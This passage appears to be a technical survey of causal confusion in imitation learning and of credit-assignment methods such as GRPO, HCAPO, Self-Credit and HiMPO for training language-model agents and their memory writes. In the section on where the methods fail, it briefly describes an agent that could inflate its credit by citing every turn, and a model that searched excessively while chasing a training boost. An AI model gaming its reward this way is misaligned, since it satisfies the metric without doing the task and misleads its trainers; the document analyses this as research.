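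Most of the changes were to or from zero, and the errors roughly cancelled out. Re-reading may therefore be good enough for estimating an average over many tokens, but it is unreliable for picking out individual ones. When Matteson selected tokens with large estimated effects, 68% of the tokens selected using either re-reading or resuming were selected using both, compared with 84% for two identical runs. The tests covered only close choices in one kind of task. Matteson also develops a tool for saving model states, but recommends the fixed-order software where it is available.

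### When a longer history made a driver worse

Extra information in a log can mislead an agent, just as a missing confounder can. In imitation learning, an agent learns to predict an expert's recorded actions and then acts on its predictions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. If the dashboard is in the model's input, the model can learn to predict braking from the light. On the road, it then brakes only if the light is already on, so it may never start braking. If the light is hidden during training, the model has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

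A history of past actions can have the same effect as the light. If an expert changes action once every 20 steps, repeating the previous action correctly predicts the next one 95% of the time, but an agent that only does this never responds to anything on the road. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and others, who trained two drivers in a realistic video game, only one of which saw the car's past positions.

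| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The driver with the history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. The collision counts varied widely, so they are weaker evidence of worse driving than the difference in distance.

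De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five simpler tasks by adding the previous action to the observations. In Pong, for example, they showed it as a small symbol on the screen. Policies with and without this information predicted expert actions almost perfectly. When the policies performed the tasks themselves, those with the information needed many more demonstrations or failed completely.

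To tell causes from correlations, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the environment and kept those that earned the most reward. This identified the true causes within tens of episodes in two control tasks. The method requires inputs that separate the relevant features from the misleading ones, and they tested it only in simplified settings.

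Later work is less consistent. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the tendency to repeat the previous action the copycat problem. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that policies with long histories still often perform worse, but that modern diffusion-based robot policies depend too little on past actions rather than too much. According to *BPP* (2026), a long history contains other misleading patterns even without a record of actions, so the paper proposes keeping only key frames.

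### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A model trained on an expert's record can also go wrong because the expert knew something the model cannot see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Each entry in the record shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, which is always the prize.

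A model trained on this record correctly learns that whatever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then chooses a box itself, it can only guess, but it still predicts a prize with certainty. It has treated its own guess as evidence of the expert's knowledge. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Their correction uses Judea Pearl's notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ for an action that comes from outside the process that produced the record:

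$$P(\text{prize in box 1} \mid a = 1) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize in box 1} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The agent should learn from the consequences of its action but not from the fact that it chose the action.

Over repeated choices, self-delusion can prevent the agent from correcting a mistake. Ortega and colleagues give another example, a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert chooses the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. When the agent sees the expert choose an arm, it should therefore multiply the odds that this arm is the best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. It should then multiply those odds by 3 if the arm pays, or divide them by 3 if it doesn't.

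| How the agent treats its own choice | Odds after a payout | Odds after no payout |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence | ×18 | ×2 |
| Not as evidence | ×3 | ÷3 |

An agent that treats its own choices as evidence becomes more confident in an arm it chooses, even when the arm gives no reward. In one of three sample runs, it chose the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. An agent that didn't treat its choices as evidence came to favour the best arm in all three of its runs.

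Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, varied how often the expert and the feedback were wrong in a similar task. An agent that treated its past actions as the expert's matched the expert in some settings, but a small change in either error rate could make it repeat its first choice indefinitely. Based on the odds, the change may be this sudden because choosing a wrong arm raises its credibility, while the feedback lowers it on average, and the agent's behavior changes where these two effects balance. With Ortega's expert, a wrong arm would lose credibility on average only if the feedback were wrong less than about 10% of the time, and it is wrong 25% of the time.

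Ortega and colleagues get around the problem by having the agent act while an expert who knows the hidden information shows what it should have done. Swamy and colleagues prove that training on the agent's own interaction can also work under certain assumptions, including that the agent can recover from early mistakes. In several simulated control tasks, agents trained this way used their history to identify hidden conditions, while agents trained only on expert records did worse with the history than without it.

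Douglas and colleagues found that further training on a model's own attempts can correct its expectations without an expert. They trained a small transformer on examples of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten settings never changed, but the other five were random and known only to the experts. The model learned to expect success after setting the last five switches, even though it was guessing them. Training it on its own attempts, with failures marked as failures, reduced a measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. It still opened the lock about as often as before (17% of the time, up from 16%) because it still didn't know the random settings.

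Language models show a related problem on long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that they make more errors when their own earlier errors are in the context, and that asking them to check their work doesn't fully solve this. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but only because the task didn't depend on older ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the finding, saying that the effect doesn't depend on model size and is absent when the model reasons before answering. The cause may differ from the one in the box example, where even a perfect predictor would go wrong.

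### When prediction is enough

An agent that predicts reward accurately doesn't need to know what caused the reward if its behaviour will not change. De Haan and colleagues note that misleading correlations are harmless when the agent meets the same distribution of situations in use as in training. For example, a passenger can safely predict braking from the dashboard light.

Prediction is also enough if the log records everything that influenced both the action and the reward, and contains enough examples of each action. In the box example, a model that could see where the prize was would choose correctly and predict the right result. Ortega and colleagues add that the error becomes negligible when observations are informative enough to reveal the hidden factor.

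An agent that learns from its own randomised choices is also well placed to tell causes from correlations, provided that the log includes everything those choices depended on. No expert with unrecorded information chose its actions, so differences in average return between actions reflect the actions' effects under its current policy.

Predictions become unreliable when an agent uses them to change its behaviour while a hidden influence remains, as happens when an agent learns from someone else's log. Zhang distinguishes four kinds of evidence: comparisons from restored states, logged data that meets the two conditions, counterfactuals generated by a model, and plain predictions. All four can be useful for training, but only the first two support a claim about cause. The coding assistant could still use predictions to choose which of several hundred turns to test.

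### Removing one item and running again

The test for an item in the history follows from the same comparison. The coding assistant's developers could test Monday's note about the configuration file like this:

1. Restore the project as it was on Friday, before the assistant chose which file to edit.
2. Run the assistant several times with the full history.
3. Repeat this without changing anything, to measure how much identical runs differ.
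4. Run it the same number of times with the note removed.
5. Compare the effect of removing the note with the difference between the identical groups.

Removing the note makes the model's stored execution state unusable, because the note has already influenced it. The model has to process the edited history from the beginning. In the other groups, it should also process the full history from the beginning, so that the test doesn't mix the effect of the note with the effect of reprocessing. Software that does arithmetic in a fixed order would remove the rounding differences.

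Suppose the assistant leaves the configuration file alone in 18 of 20 runs with the note, 17 of 20 in the identical group, and 8 of 20 without the note. The identical groups differ by 5 percentage points, while removing the note lowers the rate by nearly 50, so the note clearly affects the assistant's behaviour. A drop from 18 to 16 would be weak evidence, since chance often produces differences that large between groups of 20. Detecting a true drop from 90% to 80% would take about 100 runs in each group.

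Removing the note also shortens the context, which might affect the result by itself. Replacing the note with irrelevant text of the same length would control for this. If another file contains a copy of the note, the developers would have to remove both at once.

The test measures how the assistant behaves, not how the developer would have reacted. It also applies only to the assistant's current policy. If the assistant never reads its notes, removing a note doesn't change its behavior, even if a better policy could use that note to earn more reward.

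## Credit across the turns of a language-model agent

A developer can test one note by running the coding assistant twenty times with it and twenty times without it, but repeating this for every turn of every training rollout would take far too much computation. Most training methods for language-model agents use only the rollouts already collected. The standard method does not distinguish between the turns of a rollout when assigning credit.

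### One score for every token

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) runs the current model several times on the same task and gives each rollout an outcome reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, write the advantage of rollout $j$ in a group of $G$ as

$$\hat{A}^j = \frac{R^j - \mathrm{mean}(R^1,\dots,R^G)}{\mathrm{std}(R^1,\dots,R^G) + \epsilon}$$

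where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token that the model wrote in the rollout gets this same advantage. Training makes the tokens more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability.

Suppose one of four rollouts succeeds. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each failed one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If all four had succeeded or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

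A hypothetical search agent has to find the birth year of the architect of a certain town hall. Its successful rollout has five turns:

1. It searches for the hall's architect and finds a name.
2. It searches for the town's market days, which have nothing to do with the question.
3. It searches for the architect's name and gets a list of pages.
4. It opens the architect's biography, which gives the year.
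5. It answers.

In another rollout, the agent found the name through a different search and reached the same list, but it opened a page about someone else with that name and gave the wrong year. In the remaining two, it searched for the hall's opening ceremony, found nothing useful and guessed.

GRPO gives all five turns of the successful rollout an advantage of +1.73, so it rewards searching for market days as much as opening the biography. These errors can average out. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all four rollouts had begun with the same useless search, the three decreases would have cancelled the one increase. But a useless search that appears only in the successful rollout keeps its full reward until it also turns up in failures.

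*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out a second problem with GRPO, which compares every turn with the average result from the start of the task. By turn 4, the agent has a list that includes the right page, and its chance of success is probably well above 25%, but GRPO still measures the turn against 25%. A second network could estimate the value of each state, but it would need about as much memory as the model itself, and Tan and colleagues say its estimates are poor when tasks are long and rewards are rare.

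Real rollouts can be much longer than five turns. Zhang estimates 5 to 20 turns and 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for simulated household and shopping tasks. For SWE-bench, where agents fix real software bugs, Zhang estimates 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one SWE-bench setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and GRPO would give every token in a rollout the same advantage. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers, also find that a single score becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Zhang also cites experiments in which agents trained on such scores settled into repeating the same safe actions, a failure called the echo trap.

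### The range of remedies

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026. Of these, 56 propose a way of assigning credit in language-model training, and the other 13 address related topics such as reward design and exploration. Zhang classifies the methods by the unit that receives credit, which can be a token, a segment of reasoning, a turn or one agent in a team, and by how they calculate that credit.

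| Approach | Example |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | sample several continuations from a point in the rollout and average their results |
| Temporal difference | learn the value of each turn from the turn that follows |
| Language model as critic | have a model that knows the right answer judge each turn |
| Game theory | average a segment's contribution over many combinations of segments |
| Information theory | measure how much a turn raises the estimated probability of success |

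The information-theoretic example resembles RUDDER, which rewards each step with the change in predicted return. Monte Carlo methods are hard to use with agents because sampling continuations from the middle of a rollout requires restoring the environment to that point each time. The methods below avoid this by getting more information from rollouts that GRPO would collect anyway.

### Comparing rollouts that pass through the same state

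Group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO), which Feng and colleagues published in 2025, keeps GRPO's comparison of whole rollouts and adds a comparison of turns that started from the same state. With equal weight on both, the advantage of a turn is

$$A_t = \hat{A}^{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{G_t - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{same state}}(G)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{same state}}(G)}$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted return from that turn on.

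Two of the four rollouts in the example reached the same list of pages. The one that opened the biography succeeded and the other failed, so the added term is +1 for opening the biography and −1 for opening the wrong page, which brings the totals to +2.73 and −1.58. No other rollout reached the state from which the agent searched for market days, so that search has no comparison and stays at +1.73. All four rollouts share the starting state, so for the first turn the added term only repeats GRPO's comparison.

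GiGPO takes less compute than restoring a state and trying two actions from it, and can substitute for doing so. It matches only what the agent can observe, so, as Zhang notes, the result does not by itself show what a turn caused. It also depends on states recurring, as they do in ALFWorld, a text-based household where an agent finds and moves objects, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. An agent that writes its own search queries may rarely see the same results twice.

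### Scoring each turn in hindsight

Hindsight Credit Assignment Policy Optimization (HCAPO), which Tan and colleagues published in March 2026, adapts hindsight credit assignment to language-model agents. Instead of training a separate model to estimate how likely each action was given the outcome, it puts the successful final state into the language model's prompt and measures how likely the model would then be to write each action it took:

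$$\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{5\,|a_t|}\sum_{j} \log \pi(y_j \mid y_{<j}, s_t, s_{\text{final}})\right)$$

Here $y_j$ are the tokens of action $a_t$ and $|a_t|$ is their number. The factor of 5, a setting that Tan and colleagues chose, draws the scores closer together. HCAPO then divides each score by the average score in the same rollout and keeps the result between 0.8 and 1.2:

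$$\rho_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\bar{\pi}_{\text{hind}}},\; 0.8,\; 1.2\right)$$

The method multiplies the turn's discounted return by $\rho_t$, standardises the result across the group and adds it to GRPO's advantage. In a successful rollout, it replaces any negative added term with zero, so no turn's advantage is lower than it would be under GRPO.

Suppose that, given the ending of the successful rollout, the model assigns an average probability of 0.2 to the tokens of the market-days search, 0.8 to those of the other searches and 0.9 to those of the last two turns. The formula turns these into scores of 0.72, 0.96 and 0.98, which average 0.92 over the five turns. The ratio for the market-days search is 0.79, which the clip raises to 0.8, while the other ratios are between 1.04 and 1.07. If every rollout has five turns and the discount factor is 0.95, the total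 advantage is +2.88 for the market-days search and +3.70 for opening the biography.

Dividing by the rollout's average makes the calculation easy. But unlike the original method, it can give an above-average score to an action that contributed nothing, if the action is routine and easy to predict with or without knowing the outcome. HCAPO's hindsight scores also can't separate the credit given to different turns of a failed rollout, because each ratio is multiplied by a return of 0.

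Tan and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave low scores to preparatory actions, such as walking to a place or opening a container, so they tested an optional step that averages each turn's result with the next turn's.

| Method, with Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| HCAPO with averaging | 96.9% | not reported |

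Without the averaging, HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between training runs. Tan and colleagues also copied the GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers instead of running those methods.

On a smaller model, success on ALFWorld rose from 72.8% to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0% as the weight of the added term increased from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 1. This shows that the added term helps, but the gain may not come from the hindsight scores, because the term also includes a discount that GRPO lacks. In a 15-step rollout, a discount factor of 0.95 reduces the first turn's return to 49% of the last turn's, while the hindsight ratio can change one turn relative to another by a factor of at most 1.5. A run with the ratio fixed at 1 would have separated the two effects. The discount could also help explain why HCAPO's agents needed fewer steps in WebShop, about 5.8 compared with 7.8 for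 GRPO.

The method takes little compute because the model only has to score text it has already written. This scoring took about 8.3% of the training time. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that small models may give imprecise scores and that a prompt containing the outcome differs from the model's usual input.

### Letting the agent cite its own turns

Self-Credit, which Yin and colleagues at Meta published in October 2026, uses the summaries an agent writes during compaction. When the context reaches 16,384 tokens, the agent summarises its progress and ends with a list of the decisive turns, usually two to five. The list determines which turns get extra credit. The agent writes one more summary after its final answer so that it can also cite the last few turns.

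The program then checks the citations against the other rollouts of the same task. It treats two searches as the same if the documents they both returned make up at least 60% of all the documents that either returned. Two openings match if they opened the same document. For each cited turn, $n_+$ is the number of successful rollouts that cite a matching turn and $n_-$ is the number of failed ones, including the current rollout. The turn's weight is

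$$w_t = \begin{cases} 2.5 & \hat{A}>0,\ n_-=0,\ n_+\ge 2\\ 1 & \hat{A}>0,\ n_->0\\ 1.5 & \hat{A}>0,\ \text{otherwise}\\ 1.5 \to 1 & \hat{A}<0,\ n_+=0,\ n_-\ge 2\\ 1 & \hat{A}<0,\ \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and its new advantage is $w_t\hat{A}$. A turn that several successful rollouts cite, and no failed ones, gets the largest boost. If a failed rollout cites it too, it gets no boost. A turn that only failures cite, at least twice, gets a larger penalty, which shrinks to the normal level over the course of training so that the agent explores more later on. Turns that the agent doesn't cite have a weight of 1. In successful rollouts, summaries and final answers get 1.5 automatically.

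Suppose the successful rollout in the example cites turns 1, 3 and 4. Turn 3, the search for the architect's name, gets no boost because the rollout that gave the wrong year also cites that search. Turns 1 and 4 have a weight of 1.5, which raises their advantage to +2.60. If the two rollouts that guessed both cite their search for the opening ceremony, the advantage of that search falls from −0.58 to −0.87 early in training.

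| Turn in the successful rollout | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO | Self-Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for the hall's architect | 1.73 | 3.46 | 3.28 | 2.60 |
| 2. Search for market days | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2.88 | 1.73 |
| 3. Search for the architect's name | 1.73 | 1.73 | 3.51 | 1.73 |
| 4. Open the biography | 1.73 | 2.73 | 3.70 | 2.60 |
| 5. Answer | 1.73 | 1.73 | 3.83 | 2.60 |

The methods scale their advantages differently, so values can only be compared within a column. The methods give the useless search a smaller advantage than some of the useful turns, but none of them penalises it, so the agent still has to learn from other rollouts that the search doesn't help.

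Yin and colleagues show a real rollout in which the agent had to identify a rapper's viral song from biographical clues. It searched once, opened two pages that pointed to a rapper and a song, and then opened two pages about a different rapper born in the same month. In its summary, the agent cited the first three turns, left out the two dead ends, and noted that one clue, about the father of the song's featured artist, still needed checking. After the compaction, it made two searches, opened one page and gave the right answer. Those three turns all found relevant documents, but the agent cited only the first two.

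### What the tests of Self-Credit found

The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that an agent answers by combining information from a fixed collection of documents. Yin and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model on 747 questions and tested them on another 83, running each training method three times. One comparison method, SUPO, also summarises the agent's context but gives every turn the same credit.

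| Method | Correct, 32B model | Correct, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| GRPO | 33.3% | 27.7% |
| GiGPO | 38.2% | 26.1% |
| SUPO | 36.9% | 32.1% |
| ECHO | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% | 40.6% |

Each question is worth 1.2 percentage points, so Self-Credit leads the next best method by about five questions with the larger model and seven with the smaller one. This is encouraging but limited evidence. With a different small model on two other sets of research questions, Self-Credit scored 39.2% on GAIA (GRPO scored 34.3%) and 16.7% on xBench-DeepSearch (GiGPO scored 12.0%).

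Yin and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method:

| Version | 32B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47.0% | 40.6% |
| Citations, but no comparison across rollouts | 41.0% | 28.9% |
| No extra penalty for repeated failures | 34.9% | 26.5% |
| Boost kept for turns that failures also cite | 41.0% | 31.3% |
| Comparison applied to every turn | 42.2% | 27.7% |
| Comparison applied to random turns | 38.6% | 32.5% |

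For the smaller model, citations without the comparison did worse than SUPO, which gives no turn-level credit. The agent's own judgement of which turns mattered apparently helped only after the program had checked it. Removing only the penalty for repeated failures was worse than removing the whole comparison. Yin and colleagues report that without the penalty, the smaller model searched excessively and failed to settle on an answer, probably because it was pursuing the boost. They give no margins of error for these versions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

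They also compared the cited turns with the searches that had found a document containing the answer. They measured the match with F1, which is high only if most of the cited turns are correct and most of the correct turns are cited. The larger model scored 59.7%, while citing every turn would have scored 43.1%.

ECHO, which Xie and colleagues published in 2026, has the agent select turns instead of writing a summary. As Yin and colleagues describe it, the agent picks earlier turns to carry into its next context, and in successful rollouts the credit goes to the turns it picked. In their runs, the agent could pick up to five turns, and the three most recent turns were also kept word for word. If the agent in the example kept turns 1, 3 and 4, the search for market days would get none of this credit, unlike in the other methods. But if the agent doesn't select a useful turn, that turn gets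 no credit and its contents disappear from the context, whereas in Self-Credit the summary can preserve a fact from a turn that the agent didn't cite. ECHO learns which turns to credit from successful rollouts only, so it has no equivalent of the penalty for repeated failures.

### Where the methods can fail

An agent trained with Self-Credit could cite every turn, which would give most turns in a successful rollout the same boost and make the credit nearly uniform again. The prompt tells the agent not to do this, but the format check rejects only an empty list. The comparison across rollouts offers some protection, because turns that also appear in failures lose their boost. However, the list of citations gets the same credit whenever the rollout succeeds, even if the citations are wrong, so the agent has no direct incentive to cite accurately.

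Self-Credit also assumes that each turn contributes to the outcome independently of the others. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, since an agent can't open a document until a search has found it. In turn 3 of the example, the agent had to search for the architect's name to succeed, but the search lost its boost because another rollout made the same search and then opened the wrong page. Comparing whole sequences of turns would avoid this problem, but few sequences would match.

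The methods are hard to rank because researchers have tested them on different tasks. Yin and colleagues did not compare Self-Credit with HCAPO. Both papers include GiGPO, but its results vary widely. In the figures that Tan and colleagues use, GiGPO beats GRPO by 13.2 points on ALFWorld. In Yin and colleagues' tests on GAIA, it scored 13.3%, below both GRPO (34.3%) and the untrained model (23.4%). Yin and colleagues developed a rival method, but they used GiGPO's official code. GiGPO may be unsuited to open-ended research because it relies on recurring states.

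Zhang found similar obstacles in an audit of 42 of the surveyed papers, which were not a random sample. Of these, 40 compared their method with one that scores whole rollouts, and 39 tested what their credit rule contributed. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget, only 10 repeated the training to measure how much the results varied, and 21 reported no uncertainty. Zhang calls for a shared benchmark in which researchers can restore the environment at known decision points and compare methods with the same budget. It is also unknown whether a fixed budget is better used for more rollouts with crude credit or fewer with finer credit.

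All of these methods need several scored rollouts of the same task, but the coding assistant's week with the developer happened only once. The team training the assistant could simulate the week-long project many times, treat each simulated week as one rollout, and count it as a failure if the assistant edits the protected file.

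## Learning what to write to memory

If a team trains the coding assistant on many simulated weeks and counts an edit to the protected file as a failure, the decision that most needs credit is whether the assistant writes down the developer's instruction on Monday. A memory write is an action, like a search or a file edit, but it changes only what the agent can read later. It brings no immediate reward, and any reward may come several sessions later.

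Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), a study by the developer of the Claude models, points out that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. A stored note is therefore a prediction that something will matter later. Its expected value is roughly

$$p_{\text{need}} \times p_{\text{find}} \times p_{\text{use}} \times B \; - \; C$$

Here $p_{\text{need}}$ is the probability that the fact will matter again, $p_{\text{find}}$ the probability that the agent then has the note in its context, and $p_{\text{use}}$ the probability that it then acts on the note. $B$ is the reward it gains by doing so, and $C$ accounts for the resources used to write, store and reread the note. Suppose the configuration file has a 10% chance of coming up again, the assistant finds the note 80% of the time and follows it 90% of the time, and $B$ is 4. The note is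 then worth about 0.29 before subtracting $C$. $B$ is lower if the agent can get the fact another way, such as by asking the developer, and it is negative if the note is wrong.

GRPO can train memory writes along with everything else the model produces, but it assigns the same advantage to every note in a rollout, even if one is excellent and the other nine are useless. Self-Credit doesn't distinguish between them either, because it boosts every summary in a successful rollout equally.

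### Scoring a write against the previous memory

*HiMPO* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) begins with two ways an agent can end up with a wrong final answer. In one, a search returns false evidence and the agent records it faithfully. In the other, the search returns the right evidence but the agent leaves the key fact out of its memory. The memory write is at fault only in the second case.

At every step, the agent rewrites its whole memory, then reasons, makes a tool call and receives the result. At the next step it sees only the pre-write state $H_t$, which consists of the question, the previous memory, and the latest reasoning, tool call and result. It no longer has access to anything older that isn't in the memory.

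To score a write, HiMPO first measures how easily the model could produce the correct answer $z$ with a given memory $m$ in place:

$$S(H_t, m) = \frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{\ell} \log \pi\big(z_\ell \mid H_t[m],\, z_{<\ell}\big)$$

$H_t[m]$ is the pre-write state with $m$ in the memory slot, and $z_\ell$ are the tokens of the answer. The utility of the write is the new memory's score minus the previous memory's score:

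$$\Delta_t = S(H_t, m_t) - S(H_t, m_{t-1})$$

HiMPO then standardises $\Delta_t$ across all rollouts of the same task that wrote a memory at step $t$, which gives $\hat\Delta_t$.

The hindsight check resembles HCAPO's. With the correct answer in the prompt, HiMPO measures how likely the model would be to write the memory it actually wrote. Subtracting the group's average log-probability from the write's own gives $\log\rho_t$, which is positive if the write looks more natural in hindsight than the others. The two signals combine as

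$$A^M_t = \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(\hat\Delta_t)\,\log\rho_t - \tau\big)\Big)\;\hat\Delta_t$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\tau$ are settings. If the two signals agree, the write keeps most of its credit. If they disagree, the credit shrinks.

In the town-hall example, suppose four rollouts have found and recorded the architect's birth year. Each then opens a useless page and rewrites its memory. Three keep the year, so their utility is 0. The fourth drops it, which lowers the average probability of the answer's tokens from 0.8 to 0.2, so its utility is $\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$. Standardising the four utilities gives +0.58 for each write that kept the year and −1.73 for the one that dropped it.

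Suppose also that $\log\rho$ is 0.15 for the writes that kept the year and −0.45 for the one that dropped it. With $\beta = 5$ and $\tau = 0$, the credit is +0.39 for keeping the year and −1.57 for dropping it. If the write that dropped the year had looked unusually natural in hindsight, with a $\log\rho$ of +0.45, its credit would have been −0.17.

Two adjustments follow. If the rollout succeeded anyway, HiMPO removes any negative credit. It can also pass credit back to earlier writes that laid the groundwork for later ones:

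$$\tilde A^M_t = \alpha A^M_t + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde A^M_{t+1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, if the last of three writes earned a credit of 1 and the others earned none, the second would get 0.5 and the first 0.25. The tokens of each memory then receive GRPO's advantage plus $\lambda_M \tilde A^M_t$, where $\lambda_M$ sets the strength of the added term. All other tokens receive GRPO's advantage alone. The calculation takes three scoring passes per write and generates no new text.

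The latest tool result stays in $H_t$ whichever memory is used, so a write that copies false evidence from that result changes the score very little. This is how HiMPO avoids penalizing it. However, keeping the result in $H_t$ should also weaken the credit for recording a correct fact when it first appears, and the penalty for leaving it out, because the model can still read the fact in the tool result. HiMPO seems better suited to catching a later write that drops something already in memory.

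### How well HiMPO worked

Yan and colleagues compared HiMPO with SUPO and MemPO. MemPO is an earlier method that rewards a memory for the final result and for how likely the right answer is given that memory, without subtracting the previous memory's score. All the agents in this table used Qwen2.5 models. Local Wiki Search combines several questions into one task, and its F1 score measures how many words the agent's answers share with the correct ones.

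| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, correct | FRAMES, correct | Local Wiki Search, 2 questions (F1) | Local Wiki Search, 10 questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without memory | not reported | not reported | 54.6 | 11.0 |
| SUPO | 7.8% | 22.2% | 57.9 | 16.3 |
| MemPO | 7.0% | 21.9% | 56.5 | 24.2 |
| HiMPO | 10.8% | 25.1% | 61.3 | 25.1 |

A trained memory helps a great deal when the agent has to keep track of ten questions, and it uses only about a quarter as many tokens as GRPO without memory. With ten questions, HiMPO leads MemPO by only 0.9 points, compared with 4.8 for two questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, HiMPO's agent searched 5.5 times per question, compared with 3.5 for MemPO's, and retrieved more of the relevant documents, so part of its lead there may come from more searching rather than better notes.

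With a 7-billion-parameter model, three question-answering tasks and three training runs, the full method gave exactly the right answer 49.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 48.1% without the two adjustments, to 47.3% without the hindsight check as well, and to 43.1% when the comparison with the previous memory was also removed, leaving no separate credit for memory. That comparison therefore accounted for most of the gain. On a smaller model, the hindsight check contributed about as much as the comparison.

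Yan and colleagues also tested whether the credit given to a memory write matched its effect on F1. In each of 250 rollouts, they undid one write by restoring the previous memory, then let the agent continue. Undoing the write with the highest credit lowered F1 by 0.030, compared with 0.011 for a random write and 0.003 for the write with the lowest credit. The ranking was right on average, but the correlation between credit and effect was only 0.16, so the credit for any one write is a poor guide to its effect.

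HiMPO requires a correct answer to measure against, which a week of work on a software project does not have. The agent also writes to memory at every step, so it learns what to write but not when. All the tests involved searching and answering questions, and Yan and colleagues leave coding tasks to future work.

### Rerunning a session from the same memory

HiMPO measures each write against its own starting point but ranks it against writes from other rollouts, whose memories may already be very different. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of ranking becomes unfair over many sessions, because what an agent stores or deletes changes the environment it acts in later.

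In the earlier example, the developer gave a rule on Monday about other teams' files and mentioned on Wednesday which file the other team owns. Suppose the assistant stored Monday's rule in only two of four rollouts, but stored Wednesday's comment in the same words in all four. It can later answer whether it may edit the configuration file only in the two rollouts where it stored the rule. If the score on that question counts towards the reward for Wednesday's session, GRPO gives the identical Wednesday notes an advantage of +1 in those two rollouts and −1 in the other two.

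In Memory-R2, the agent reads a recorded conversation in chunks. One prompt has the model extract facts from the chunk, and another has it insert, update or delete entries in a memory bank. A separate answering model later retrieves entries from this bank and uses them to answer questions. The reward for session $t$ is

$$R(M, Q_t, t) = \frac{1}{|Q_t|}\sum_{(q,a^*) \in Q_t} \mathrm{F1}(\hat a, a^*) \; - \; \lambda\,\mathrm{Comp}(M,t)$$

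where $M$ is the memory bank, $Q_t$ the set of questions whose evidence appeared in session $t$, $\hat a$ the answer given and $a^*$ the correct one. $\mathrm{Comp}$ penalises a memory that exceeds a fixed share of the conversation so far. If the limit were 20% and the memory took up 30%, $\mathrm{Comp}$ would be 0.1. With the $\lambda$ of 0.3 that worked best, the reward would fall by 0.03.

Training then proceeds as follows:

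1. The agent processes the whole conversation several times. Each rollout $i$ ends with its own memory bank $M_T^{(i)}$, and the program saves the memory before every session.
2. For each session, the program scores these final memories on that session's questions, $r^G_{t,i} = R(M_T^{(i)}, Q_t, T)$, and standardises the scores across the rollouts.
3. The program picks some sessions at random. For each one, it takes the saved memory from one rollout and has the agent repeat only that session several times.
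4. It scores the memory immediately after each repeat $j$, $r^L_{t,j} = R(M_t^{(j)}, Q_t, t)$, and standardises these scores among the repeats.
5. It trains the model on both sets of advantages.

Since all the repeats begin with the same memory, earlier notes can't cause the differences between them. If the saved memory contains Monday's rule, only repeats that store Wednesday's comment can answer the question. But if the saved memory lacks the rule, every repeat fails, so the question gives no information about Wednesday's notes. The repeats also can't show whether a later session will delete a good note, so the method still compares final memories.

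Restoring a state is much easier here than for most agents because the conversation is a fixed transcript, so the program only has to restore the memory bank. But a fixed transcript also means the agent's notes never affect what the user does next. A real developer who saw the assistant edit the protected file might repeat her instruction or close the session.

### The effect of fairer comparisons

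The main test was LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations spread over many sessions. Yan and colleagues trained on two conversations and tested on seven. With the same 7-billion-parameter model throughout, Memory-R2 scored an F1 of 50.6, against 43.1 for Memory-R1, an earlier method that also uses reinforcement learning. A language model acting as judge accepted 81.0% of Memory-R2's answers and 61.5% of Memory-R1's.

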